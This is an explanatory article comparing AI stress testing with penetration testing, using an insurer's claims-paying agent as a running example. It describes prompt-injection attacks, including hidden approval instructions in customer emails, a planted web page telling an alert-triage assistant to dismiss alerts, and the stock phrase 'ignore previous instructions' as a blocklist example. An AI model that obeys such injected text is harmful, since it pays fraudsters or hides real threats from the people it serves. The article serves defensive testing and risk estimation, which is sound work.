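# Stress testing AI systems to estimate risk, and how it differs from penetration testing

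## What does it mean to stress test an AI system?

Stress testing an AI system means running it under hostile, unfamiliar and extreme conditions to learn how often it fails, how badly, and how much the organisation using it could lose as a result. It applies to predictive models, which classify or score things; language models, which produce text; and agents, which take actions such as sending messages or making payments. It overlaps with penetration testing, which is an authorised attempt to get past the security of an application, system or network by imitating real attacks.

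Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to settle claims of under £500, while staff handle larger ones. The agent reads customers' emails and damage photos, decides what the policy covers, and pays without anyone checking first. It settles 200,000 claims a year, about 10,000 of them after storms. Before the launch, the developers tested the agent on several thousand old claims that weren't used in its training, and it decided 99% of them correctly. The head of claims still does not know how the agent will behave in a week of floods, or when a fraudster writes to it.

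### How a model learns, and what a held-out test measures

Nobody writes out the rules by which a machine-learning model decides. Developers collect examples, such as photos of damaged ceilings together with the sums that staff paid for them, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers come close to the recorded ones. A loss function, ℓ, puts a figure on each miss, and training drives down the average loss over the examples at hand. But the developers want a low loss on cases that have not arrived yet. Dalhousie University's *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, a set of course notes, defines this true risk as

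R = E[ℓ(y, f(x))]

where x is an input, y the right answer, f(x) the model's answer, and E the average over the distribution P that produces the cases.

Nobody can compute R without the future cases, so developers estimate it with a held-out test. They set some of their data aside before training, then measure the model's average loss on that portion. The data must be kept out of training because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

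The estimate is sound as long as future cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. That contract doesn't cover how the model performs on particular kinds of cases, or on data from a different distribution.

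An aggregate score can hide a high error rate on a small group of cases. Suppose the claims agent gets 0.5% of ordinary claims and 8% of storm claims wrong. Over a year, it makes 950 mistakes on 190,000 ordinary claims and 800 on 10,000 storm claims. With 1,750 mistakes in 200,000 claims, the agent is right more than 99% of the time, but roughly one storm customer in twelve gets a wrong decision. If the old claims all came from a calm year, the agent would score 99.5% on held-out claims from that training distribution, and the score would not reflect its errors on storm claims.

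Two models with the same score can also differ in ways the score doesn't measure. D'Amour and colleagues trained models on the same data with the same code, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets a model's starting values. The models performed alike on held-out data but differently on inputs designed to probe particular weaknesses. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Many different rules fit the training examples equally well, and which one a model learned was more or less accidental. The researchers call this underspecification.

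A separate, simpler problem arises when the data contain a shortcut. One skin-lesion classifier relied heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around lesions they already think are cancerous. If the held-out photos have the same ink marks, the shortcut raises the classifier's score. An insurer's model could similarly learn to associate photos containing a tape measure with honest claims.

High scores are now easy to get. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, current methods score about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and the field treats the test as solved. Harder tests have the same weakness. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a Microsoft Research team tested six leading models of the GPT-5 generation that scored well on medical benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The models often still guessed right when the team removed key inputs such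 as images. Trivial changes to the wording also flipped their answers. If a model can answer a question about an X-ray without the X-ray, a hospital would want to know what it is relying on.

Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on general research tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, and made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most agents coped well with the tool failures, but rewording hurt some of them much more, which is odd because a paraphrase seems like the milder test. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Over two years of releases, accuracy climbed but reliability improved only slightly, although recent models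 broke rules much less often than earlier ones and better estimated their own chances of being right. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so its results apply only to everyday variation.

Such inconsistency also undermines the usual methods of software testing, which assume that a program gives the same output for the same input and that the tester knows the correct output beforehand. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that machine-learning systems violate both assumptions. The same email may produce a payment on Monday and a refusal on Tuesday, and two experienced claims handlers may disagree about which was right. A pass or fail on one run is therefore weak evidence, and testers have to measure how often the system passes or fails over many runs.

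### Where the idea comes from

The term "stress test" comes from engineering. Engineers load a beam until it breaks to learn how much it can carry and how it fails. Makers of aircraft sensors run them in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration for the same reason. An AI system, however, has no single breaking load. It may handle a thousand strange emails and then fail on one that differs from them by a few words.

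Stress testing an AI system more closely resembles stress testing a bank. *An International Survey of Stress Tests* (Fender, Gibson and Mosser, 2001) reported on 43 large banks that were running a total of 293 scenarios in 2000. A typical scenario tested how much a bank's portfolio would lose if the stock market fell by 20%. The banks already used value-at-risk, a statistical estimate of the largest loss a portfolio is likely to suffer over a given period. But value-at-risk models assume that prices will move in relation to each other as they have on average in the past, and in a crisis those relations change. In 1994 bond yields rose together in the United States, Europe and Japan, whose markets do not normally move closely together, and a model built on historical correlations could not have quantified that risk. Testing an AI system on held-out data has the same limitation, because it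 also predicts the future from ordinary past cases.

Bank scenarios generally come without a probability. The Committee on the Global Financial System, the central bankers' group that commissioned the survey, wrote of "exceptional but plausible events", and Fender and colleagues warned that the scenarios a bank chooses may not reflect how likely it thinks they are. Supervisors also generally left out probabilities when they adopted stress testing. Barr (2025) recalls in *Preserving the dynamism and credibility of stress testing* that American authorities first used stress tests in 2009, to restore confidence in the banks during the financial crisis. In the severe case of the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by 30% and share prices fall by about 58%. The Federal Reserve states that this is not a forecast. Many authorities rank their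 scenarios as "base", "adverse" and "severely adverse", and *Stress Testing and Other Risk Management Tools* notes that they discuss the probabilities behind those labels very little.

The result of such a test is the amount the bank would lose if a particular scenario happened, so it depends heavily on the details of the scenario. Twenty of the banks in the 2000 survey ran a scenario modelled on the crash of October 1987, but they assumed falls in American share prices ranging from 4% to 36%. A reader who is told that a bank survived "the 1987 scenario" therefore learns very little without knowing how large a fall the bank assumed.

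Stress tests of AI systems, like those of banks, give conditional results. D'Amour and colleagues define a stress test as an evaluation that probes a model by observing its outputs on "specifically designed inputs", and the immediate result is a failure rate under the conditions the designer chose. AI testers have one large advantage over bank supervisors. Nobody can stage a recession, so a bank's losses have to be calculated, whereas the insurer can send 10,000 storm claims to a copy of its agent and count the mistakes. The insurer can't use that count to estimate how many storms will occur.

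### Other things called "AI stress tests"

Software engineers also use "stress test" to mean a load test, in which they send a server more and more requests until it slows down or crashes. An AI service needs load tests, but they only measure capacity. An agent that handles insurance claims could answer every email within a second at the height of a storm and still pay every claim wrongly.

Financial supervisors use "stress test" for tests of banks. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* examines how firms respond to disruption and recover from it. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 exercise will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. The exercise tests the banks, and AI is part of the threat. The same is true of the Bank of England's work on "herding", which could deepen a market sell-off,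 as described in Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* mentions stress tests and penetration testing together as regulatory requirements for banks, and neither tests how an AI model behaves.

Some vendors also sell AI tools that carry out penetration tests. In that case the AI does the testing, and the target may be a network with no AI in it.

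### Attack, distribution shift and edge cases

Stress on an AI system comes from three sources. One is attack, in which somebody deliberately creates an input to cause a failure, called an adversarial input. A fraudster might retouch a photo so that the agent mistakes an old stain for fresh water damage. Or they might use prompt injection, adding a sentence to the email that tells the agent to approve the claim, in the hope that the language model treats it as an instruction from the insurer. Zhou adds that such inputs also come from experimenting insiders and curious users, and are sometimes harmless queries that happen to resemble an attack.

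Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use, and it can happen without an attacker. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate two causes. The population may change, as when a storm brings an insurer thousands of claims for flooded kitchens from customers who have never claimed before. Or the data may be corrupted before they reach the model, as when an update to the insurer's app compresses photos so much that cracks disappear. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) includes a similar problem in medical imaging, where the images come from a different scanner. An organisation can often see that its inputs have changed, but it is harder to find out whether the model now makes more mistakes, because the right answers arrive late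 or never. Many customers will not complain about a wrongly refused claim, and the insurer may have no other way to learn of the mistake.

Edge cases are rare but legitimate situations at the limits of what the system was built for. For example, a customer claims for a ceiling that the upstairs neighbour's insurer has already half paid for, or an executor writes on behalf of a policyholder who died between the leak and the claim. A situation that turns up once in 10,000 claims will reach the agent about 20 times a year, but a held-out set of 5,000 claims would more likely than not contain no example of it.

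Storms, edge cases and attacks overlap in practice, since fraudsters can use weather forecasts to time their attacks. They are still worth separating because testers have to estimate the frequency of each differently. Weather records and past claims give a fair idea of how often storms occur. Edge cases leave few records, so testers have to search for them. Attacks have no natural frequency, because people choose what to try and do more of whatever works. Zhou writes that hostile prompts can make otherwise unlikely failures probable.

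### Risk exposure: how often and how bad

Risk exposure is the harm or loss an organisation could suffer, given how often failures occur and how severe they are. For losses in money the simplest version is a sum over conditions:

exposure = Σ (number of cases × failure rate × average loss per failure)

Suppose a mistake costs £200 on average on an ordinary claim and £300 on a storm claim. The 950 ordinary mistakes then cost £190,000 a year, and the 800 storm mistakes cost £240,000. Storm claims make up 5% of the work but more than half of the expected loss, which the insurer could not have worked out from the 99% figure.

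Rabanser and colleagues also multiply probability by severity when they score the safety of agents. They measure risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. In their customer-service tests, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which is a concern for anyone whose agent makes payments. They leave this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still score well. Multiplying frequency by severity can also hide important differences, though to a lesser degree. A thousand overpayments of £20 and a single £20,000 failure give the same total, but a company may be able to absorb the first and not the second. The results should therefore show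 frequency and severity alongside their product.

Severity also depends on whether anything can catch the system's mistakes before they cause harm. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone. If the insurer's staff approved each payment, they would catch some of the 1,750 mistakes before anybody lost money.

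The £500 limit also caps losses, but only on each individual claim. If a fraudster finds a wording that the agent always obeys and submits 1,000 false claims for £450 each before anyone notices, the insurer loses £450,000, more than it loses to all the year's honest mistakes. The insurer could not have estimated this loss from past claims, because no such failures had occurred before the fraudster found the wording.

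## How does it differ from a penetration test?

A fraudster could find a wording that always gets an insurer's AI claims agent to pay, without breaking into anything. The insurer's passwords would still be secret, its servers would run normally, and the agent would make each payment using its own permissions. A traditional penetration test could therefore find nothing wrong. A stress test could show how often the wording works but miss an unprotected customer database on the same network.

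### What a penetration tester does

Security professionals often start from the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In it, Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) and their co-authors define a penetration test much as above, as an imitation of real attacks meant to find ways around security features. *CHECK penetration testing*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), uses a similar definition. Most testers look for combinations of weaknesses, because two small weaknesses together can give an attacker more access than either does alone.

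NIST divides a penetration test into four phases. In planning, the testers and their client agree on the rules, set goals and record management's approval. No testing takes place yet. In discovery, the testers first gather information by scanning the network for machines and running services, noting software versions, and collecting employees' names from public web pages. Some also search the bins for written-down passwords. The testers then compare their findings with databases of known vulnerabilities.

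In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful attack confirms a weakness that a vulnerability scanner could only report as possible. The first success often gives limited access, so the testers use it to return to discovery, and they alternate between the two phases until they know how far an intruder could get. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and usually ends with a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

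NIST sorts most of the flaws that testers exploit into eight categories:

- insecure settings, especially the ones a product ships with
- faults in the kernel, the core of an operating system
- buffer overflows, in which a program doesn't check the length of its input and the excess can run as code
- programs that don't check what their input contains
- symbolic links (files that point to other files), which can trick a program into changing the wrong file
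- misuse of file descriptors, the numbers by which a system keeps track of files
- race conditions, in which an attacker strikes during the moment when a program has extra privileges
- wrong permissions on files and directories

All eight are coding or configuration mistakes, so someone can usually correct them. The list is from 2008, but old weaknesses still matter. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from November 2026, advises organisations on defending against attackers who use AI agents.

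### The claims agent, tested both ways

Suppose the insurer hires a penetration tester and gives her only the address of its claims website. She finds that the site processes photos with an outdated image library, and tries a file that exploits a known fault in it. She changes the claim number in the web address to see whether another customer's claim opens. She types a database command into the policy number box. She calls the help desk, says she is a claims handler who has forgotten her password, and asks for a new one. If any of this gets her inside, she looks for the credentials the agent uses to log in to the payment service, and checks whether that service would accept a request for £5,000. She stops before any money moves, since NIST allows for tests that end when another step would do damage.

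A penetration tester needs to demonstrate a flaw only once. For example, she might report that any logged-in customer can read any other customer's claim by changing one number, and list the steps.

The stress tester works on a copy of the agent with a dummy payment service, because the test involves thousands of claims. He sends 10,000 storm claims, then sends them again with photos that the app has compressed too heavily. He adds a claim from a dead policyholder's executor and one for a ceiling that another insurer has half paid for. He also writes emails with hidden instructions to approve the claim, and sends each one many times. He might report that the agent decided 8% of storm claims wrongly, and that hidden instructions produced a false payment in 2% of attempts.

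Penetration testers have begun to send such emails too. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) includes prompt injection, adversarial images and model extraction in the penetration testing of AI. In model extraction, a tester sends a model enough queries to build a working copy of it from the answers.

Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, go further and redefine penetration. They define it as making an AI system act against the purpose it serves, provided the testers have stated who the attacker is and what that attacker can realistically do. Their example is an assistant that ranks security alerts for human analysts. An attacker with no login puts up a web page containing text that tells automated readers to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant reads the page and downgrades a serious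 alert, the attacker has penetrated the system without compromising any server. To test for this, they would first run the assistant without the planted text to check that it rates the alert correctly, since it might have got that alert wrong anyway. They would then add the text and repeat the run many times.

The fraudster's wording would count as penetration under this definition, but the agent's storm mistakes would not, because nobody induced them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list distribution shift, ambiguity and ordinary model uncertainty among the causes of failure that do not involve an adversary. They would classify the storm mistakes as "non-security model failure" and leave them to whoever is responsible for the model's quality. That boundary is sensible for a security team, but it would exclude £240,000 a year of the insurer's losses, which somebody still has to measure.

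### A flaw or a rate

| | Penetration test | Stress test of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn whether an attacker can get past the security, and how far | To learn how often and how badly the system fails under chosen conditions |
| Need for an attacker | Always | Only for the attack scenarios; storms and edge cases need none |
| Unit of finding | A confirmed flaw, with the steps to exploit it | A failure rate, with the conditions, number of runs and severity |
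| Repeatability | The same steps usually give the same result | The same input can give different results, so testers repeat it |
| Remedy | Correct the code or the setting | Retrain the model, change its instructions, restrict its powers or add human checks |
| Proof that a fix worked | The exploit no longer works | The rate falls over many runs, including runs with new variations |
| Skills | Networks, operating systems, exploits, evading detection | Machine learning, statistics, and knowledge of the work the system does |
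| Timing | Often once a year | Before launch, and after changes to the system or its inputs |

One demonstration is enough to prove the claim-number flaw because an attacker can repeat it at will. A single strange output from the agent is weaker evidence, and Allahbakhsh and colleagues would discount it unless the harm is severe and the attacker's route is clear. In its *AI security testing* guidance, OWASP AI Exchange, an open community of security specialists, asks testers to report how often they could reproduce a finding rather than a single pass or fail. Even at a 2% success rate, a fraudster who sends 1,000 emails can expect about 20 payments.

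AI testers also see partial successes, which are rare in penetration tests. An attack may lower a model's accuracy by only ten percentage points, and Harguess and Ward point out that testers then have to judge whether the loss matters for the system's job. That loss is probably acceptable in a photo classifier that sorts claims into queues, but it is unacceptable in one that approves payments.

Proving that a repair worked is also harder in a stress test. The penetration tester changes the claim number again, gets an error message, and can close the finding. The stress tester may rerun a hidden instruction 20 times and see it fail every time, but an attack that worked 2% of the time before the repair would fail 20 times in a row about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67) even if the repair had done nothing. He also has to try new wordings, since the developers may have blocked only the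 ones in his first report.

The two tests also differ in when they need repeating, because of cost and because AI systems change. NIST suggests that an annual penetration test may be enough, because the tests are expensive and running real exploits on live systems is dangerous, though it also describes any assessment as a snapshot of security. An AI system can change even when its servers don't. Allahbakhsh and colleagues list several such changes, including new model versions, revised prompts, different documents for the model to consult, extra tools and accumulated memory. A stress test also goes out of date when conditions outside the system change, for example if customers start sending videos of leaks instead of photos.

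### Why prompt injection has no patch

The table's row on remedies leaves out a disagreement about whether developers can ever repair some of these weaknesses. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued that security professionals were wrong to liken prompt injection to SQL injection, a weakness that web developers know well.

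SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. When a customer types a claim number, the insurer's website puts it into a command that means "fetch the claim with this number". If the website simply pastes the text in, an attacker can type a number followed by another command, such as one that fetches every claim, and the database will carry out both. This attack, called SQL injection, is nearly 30 years old.

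The fix is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately as the value for the blank. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains, and cannot run it as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them.

Prompt injection resembles this problem in that developers put their own instructions and the customer's email into one prompt. It differs in that a language model has no separate blank for the email. The model takes the whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nothing in this mechanism separates the instructions from the data.

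Developers can try to detect injected instructions, train models to prioritize the real ones, or mark which parts of a prompt are data. David C accepts that these methods make attacks harder, but argues that they try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is even weaker, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

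David C therefore proposes treating the model as a "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and to limit what they can achieve. The worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

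That leads to a design rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is reading text from somebody, it should have no more privileges than that person. The rule is hard for the insurer to follow, because customers have no right to pay themselves, but the agent's whole job is to pay them based on their emails. The insurer could instead have ordinary code check every payment. A persuasive email can't affect this code, because it doesn't take the emails as input. The code could confirm that the policy is active and that the bank account belongs to the policyholder, and hold back the eleventh payment to the same account.

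Some risk remains even then, and David C writes that security teams and the people who own the risk need to know that no product will remove it. They have to manage it through design and operation, including logs that could reveal an attacker's early failed attempts. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task. The owner of a website with an SQL injection flaw can order a repair, but the insurer's head of claims, who owns the risk of the agent being fooled, has to decide whether to accept it. For that decision, a test that estimates how often the agent is fooled and the likely loss is more useful than one that only shows the flaw exists.

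David C also warns that the history of SQL injection could repeat itself. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few developers had protected them, and developers adopted better habits only after a decade of breaches. The NCSC has kept the same position since. In August, Mascellino (2026) reported in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that the NCSC was urging organisations to run agents in sandboxes (closed-off environments), with human oversight and tight access control. These measures limit the damage if an agent is fooled, and they don't depend on making the model immune.

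David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject the claim that separating instructions from data is impossible. They cite two research efforts, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, that try to restore an order of authority or a structural divide between the two, and conclude that the separation in current systems is fragile and hard to verify over many steps. Developers therefore have no guarantee of separation today, though they may have one in the future. An insurer that wants to launch this year would have to do so without that guarantee.

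### Is the contrast overstated?

The table oversimplifies penetration testing. According to NIST, a penetration test can do more than list flaws: it can also show how well a system tolerates realistic attacks, how sophisticated an attacker would have to be, and whether the defenders notice and respond. These are matters of degree, much like the results of a stress test. A tester who needs three weeks and a rare exploit to get into the insurer's network learns something different about its risk from one who gets in within an hour.

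Conventional attacks can also give different results each time. An attacker exploiting a race condition, for example, may need many attempts to get the timing right. Two firms may also run a penetration test differently. *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, by Knowles, Baron and McGarr, found that failures in the market for penetration tests and related assessments had left clients with ambiguous and inconsistent services. It traced the problem to the beginning and end of engagements, not to the testing methods. Still, an insurer that bought two penetration tests could not count on comparable reports.

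Some ordinary security flaws have no patch either. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. Spectre is a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers consider unpatchable in general. The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design but too entrenched to replace. Engineers deal with both by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder to carry out and adding layers of defence. David C recommends much the same for prompt injection.

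The part of a penetration test most similar to prompt injection is probably the phone call that tries to trick the help desk. NIST calls such tricks social engineering and treats them as a test of people and procedures. A software patch can't stop people from being tricked. If the tester sends a fake email to 500 staff and 40 click the link, the finding is a rate of 8%, which training may lower but not to zero. Security teams have managed this kind of residual risk for years, so it should be familiar to them when a language model reads the email.

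These objections weaken the contrast in repeatability and remedy, but it's still true that only a penetration test needs an attacker. Even the broadest penetration test doesn't send the agent a week of honest flood claims.

### The dispute over "red teaming"

Both kinds of tester may call their work red teaming, which makes the two kinds of test harder to tell apart. The name comes from Cold War military simulations in which the enemy side was red and the home side blue. Cybersecurity professionals adopted it for people who attack a building or network as a real intruder would, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

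At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models in what the organisers called a red-team competition. They tried to make the models confidently give wrong answers to maths problems or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected to the label. Its analysis cites experts who consider such prompting closer to stress testing than to traditional cyber red teaming, because it requires no hacking. CSET also warns that a definition built around prompts leaves out AI systems that don't take text, and favours safety (avoiding harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defending the system from attackers, who may steal the model without using a prompt).

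The meaning of "red teaming" is still not settled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) places AI red teaming within the wider field of testing and evaluation. It describes the main aim as covering a system's whole "harm surface", but finds no coherent theory behind the practice. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), automated methods have made red teaming harder to distinguish from safety benchmarks. An insurer that reads "this model has been red-teamed" in a supplier's brochure therefore can't tell whether someone spent an afternoon typing hostile prompts or a month attacking the supplier's servers.

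Sinha and colleagues propose treating AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams, which found little overlap between them. No cyber paper described a team exploiting an AI component, and no AI paper described scanning a system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software. The AI teams also tended to leave their threat models vague. A threat model states who might attack, with what access, knowledge and effort, and why. Without a clear one, a team can spend weeks getting a model to produce information that anyone could find with a web search.

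Some cyber red team practices could help AI testers, such as written rules of engagement and procedures for disclosing a flaw to everyone it affects. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but without such disclosure procedures, Google later released models with the same vulnerability. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) covers research with similar recommendations, including formal threat models and closer contact between testers and the people who run the system.

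Other researchers want to keep the fields separate. They argue that AI is fundamentally different from software, and that treating it as part of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a technology that is changing quickly. Some want separate centres for reporting AI vulnerabilities and separate rewards for finding them. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest way in, whether that is through the model or the website.

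That reply is convincing about attacks, and it supports a joint team, since the insurer's website and agent share the same customers, data and money. But it doesn't make all stress testing a branch of cyber red teaming, because Sinha and colleagues themselves define a red team as one that simulates adversaries. They also recommend that cyber teams learn to test under varying conditions and search for rare failures. This would give the security team some of the stress tester's methods, but the organisation would still have to ask that team to test situations in which everyone is honest.

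### Why an agent needs both tests

An agent that has been tricked acts through its tools, which are software with the usual flaws. Suppose the penetration tester finds that the insurer's payment service never checks the £500 limit, which exists only in the agent's written instructions. She rates the flaw as minor because only the agent's account can reach the service. The stress tester finds that hidden instructions produce a false payment in 2% of attempts. He assumes the limit holds, so he estimates an average loss of at most £10 per fraudulent email.

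Each of them judged reasonably from half the evidence. A fraudster who discovers both weaknesses will ask for £50,000. If the trick works as often for that sum, the average loss rises to £1,000 per email, a hundred times the stress tester's figure. Sinha and colleagues point out more generally that individually safe components can form a vulnerable system, and that good controls can make a secure system out of insecure parts.

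In this example, the penetration test measures severity and the stress test estimates frequency. To measure severity directly, the tester can follow NIST's insider scenarios, in which testers already have some access, and use the agent's own login to see how much money and data the agent can reach. That is the worst case David C describes, in which an attacker has free use of the agent's tools. The stress test then estimates how often an email could cause it.

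OWASP AI Exchange recommends combining stress testing with penetration testing for agents, and divides a penetration test of an agent into four layers: the model's reasoning, its tools, its infrastructure, and the messages between agents. Testers should send forged requests to the system that controls the tools without going through the model, because a rule that exists only in the model's instructions gives no protection against injection. They should also confirm that each safeguard works in normal conditions before attacking it, because otherwise they can't tell whether the attack made it fail or it never worked.

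If the insurer ran only the penetration test, it could close every hole in its software and still give one storm customer in twelve the wrong decision. It also wouldn't know how often the agent obeys a stranger's email. The stress test alone might measure both rates precisely but miss a flaw that lets any customer read every other customer's claims. Running both tests also shows which repair to make first. Reducing the 2% rate could take the developers months and might not succeed. A check in the payment service would immediately bring the average loss back to £10 per email, and the penetration tester could confirm that the check works by requesting £501.

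## How is a test scoped?

Scoping a test means settling in writing, before anybody sends the first claim, questions such as whether the payment service is part of the test. Nobody had told the stress tester who assumed that the £500 limit held, and he underestimated the possible loss a hundredfold.

OWASP AI Exchange divides the security testing of an AI system into eight general steps:

1. Define the objectives and scope, in line with the organisation's goals, legal duties and risk management.
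2. Understand the system, including the model, its uses and where it will run.
3. Identify threats, including who might attack and through which openings.
4. Develop attack scenarios and edge cases.
5. Run the tests, by hand or automatically.
6. Assess the risks and document the weaknesses.
7. Decide what to repair first, make the repairs, and work out the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after them.
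8. Test again to check that the repairs worked.

The first four of these steps define the scope of the test. The steps are about attackers, but they also work for storms if step 3 covers what weather, customers and software updates could do to the system.

AI systems are used in too many different ways for one standard test to suit them all. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, therefore offers organisations a four-stage method for building an assessment from their own objectives. The insurer's objective is to decide whether to launch the agent, so each choice below should help the head of claims make that decision.

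### What counts as the system

The narrowest test covers only the model. Testers send it text and read its replies. But the claims agent also includes the developers' instructions, a filter that screens incoming emails, the policy documents it consults and the payment tool. Even a well-behaved model can pay the wrong person if the system gives it the wrong policy document.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot in 2025 that paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms. Its *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) says the pilot started from the belief that work on model safety is "necessary, but not sufficient" for real applications. IMDA, the Singaporean authority behind the pilot, later drew on it for a set of voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026).

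People can be part of the system too. NIST (2024) planned a series of evaluations, called ARIA, to study "the combined system of models and people" rather than the model alone. If the insurer had staff approve each payment, testing only the agent would overstate the losses, while assuming that staff would catch every bad payment would understate them. OWASP AI Exchange suggests checking whether urgent wording, confusion or fatigue leads reviewers to approve a bad action they would normally stop. Similarly, a predictive model's fraud score causes harm only when a handler or a rule acts on it, so the test has to include the score above which the insurer refuses a claim.

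An even wider scope covers the system's whole life. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) separates micro-level testing of the model from macro-level testing across seven stages, from inception to retirement. At the macro level, reviewers could ask why the insurer lets an agent pay without approval at all, a question they wouldn't reach by running more test claims.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has testers start with the system and network diagrams and trace how information flows into and out of the model. Doing this for the insurer would have shown that the payment service was just outside the agent and that nobody had been assigned to test its limit.

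### Which uses, users and harms

Testers next decide whose claims to include. A policyholder typing on a phone in a flooded kitchen writes differently from a broker or an executor, and the agent may serve some of these people much better than others.

The harm depends on how the model's output is used, which the Japan AI Safety Institute asks testers to record early. The claims agent's output, for example, triggers a payment. A bad summary may mislead someone or treat them unfairly, but if another system runs the output as a database query or program code, an attacker may gain control of that system.

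Zhou groups the risks of language-model features into six categories, which make a useful checklist. For the claims agent, they might look like this:

- **Factual errors and omissions:** it misreads an exclusion in the policy.
- **Harmful or out-of-scope advice:** it tells a customer how to dry out a fuse box.
- **Privacy and security:** it quotes another customer's claim.
- **Bias:** it offers less for the same damage when the customer's name or postcode changes.
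- **Instability under change:** it starts refusing valid claims after the supplier updates the model.
- **Attack and misuse:** it obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice.

The scope should also state who bears each harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that traditional cyber red teams deal mainly with harm to the organisation. AI systems can also hurt people outside it. Wrongly refusing a claim harms the claimant but may save the insurer money at first, so a scope based only on the insurer's accounts would miss that harm.

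### Who might attack, and what the testers may see

Each attack scenario needs a threat model. A chapter on AI security from No Starch Press gives the usual order for building one: drawing the system's boundary, listing what is worth protecting, mapping data flows, and then listing the threats and ranking them by likelihood and damage. For an attack that uses hidden instructions, the insurer's threat model might describe a policyholder or a dishonest roofer who wants payment for damage that never happened. This attacker would be able to send documents and read the agent's replies, but would know nothing about the agent's internal instructions.

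Sinha and colleagues recommend basing such profiles on evidence about real attackers and updating them often, because testers have limited time and should spend it on the most likely and most damaging attacks. The insurer's own fraud files would be a good first source.

The threat model also determines when testers stop. OWASP AI Exchange has testers keep searching for inputs that mislead a model until the relevant attacker would be unable or unwilling to continue. Without such a limit, a report that testers found nothing could reflect an afternoon's work or a month's. The insurer would do better to set the limit in attempts than in hours, since a fraudster with an AI model can produce a thousand wordings very quickly.

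Besides attacking through the inbox, adversaries can interfere with a model's training data, training process or validation (*Threat Modeling for AI*, 2025). If the insurer retrains its agent each year on past payments, a fraudster whose false claims succeed this year also helps teach next year's agent that such claims are genuine. The insurer may leave this out of the test, but it should do so deliberately.

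Storm claims involve no attacker, but testers still have to specify the kinds of damage, the quality of the photos and the share of first-time claimants. The failure rate will depend on those details, just as a bank's estimated losses depended on how large a fall in share prices it assumed.

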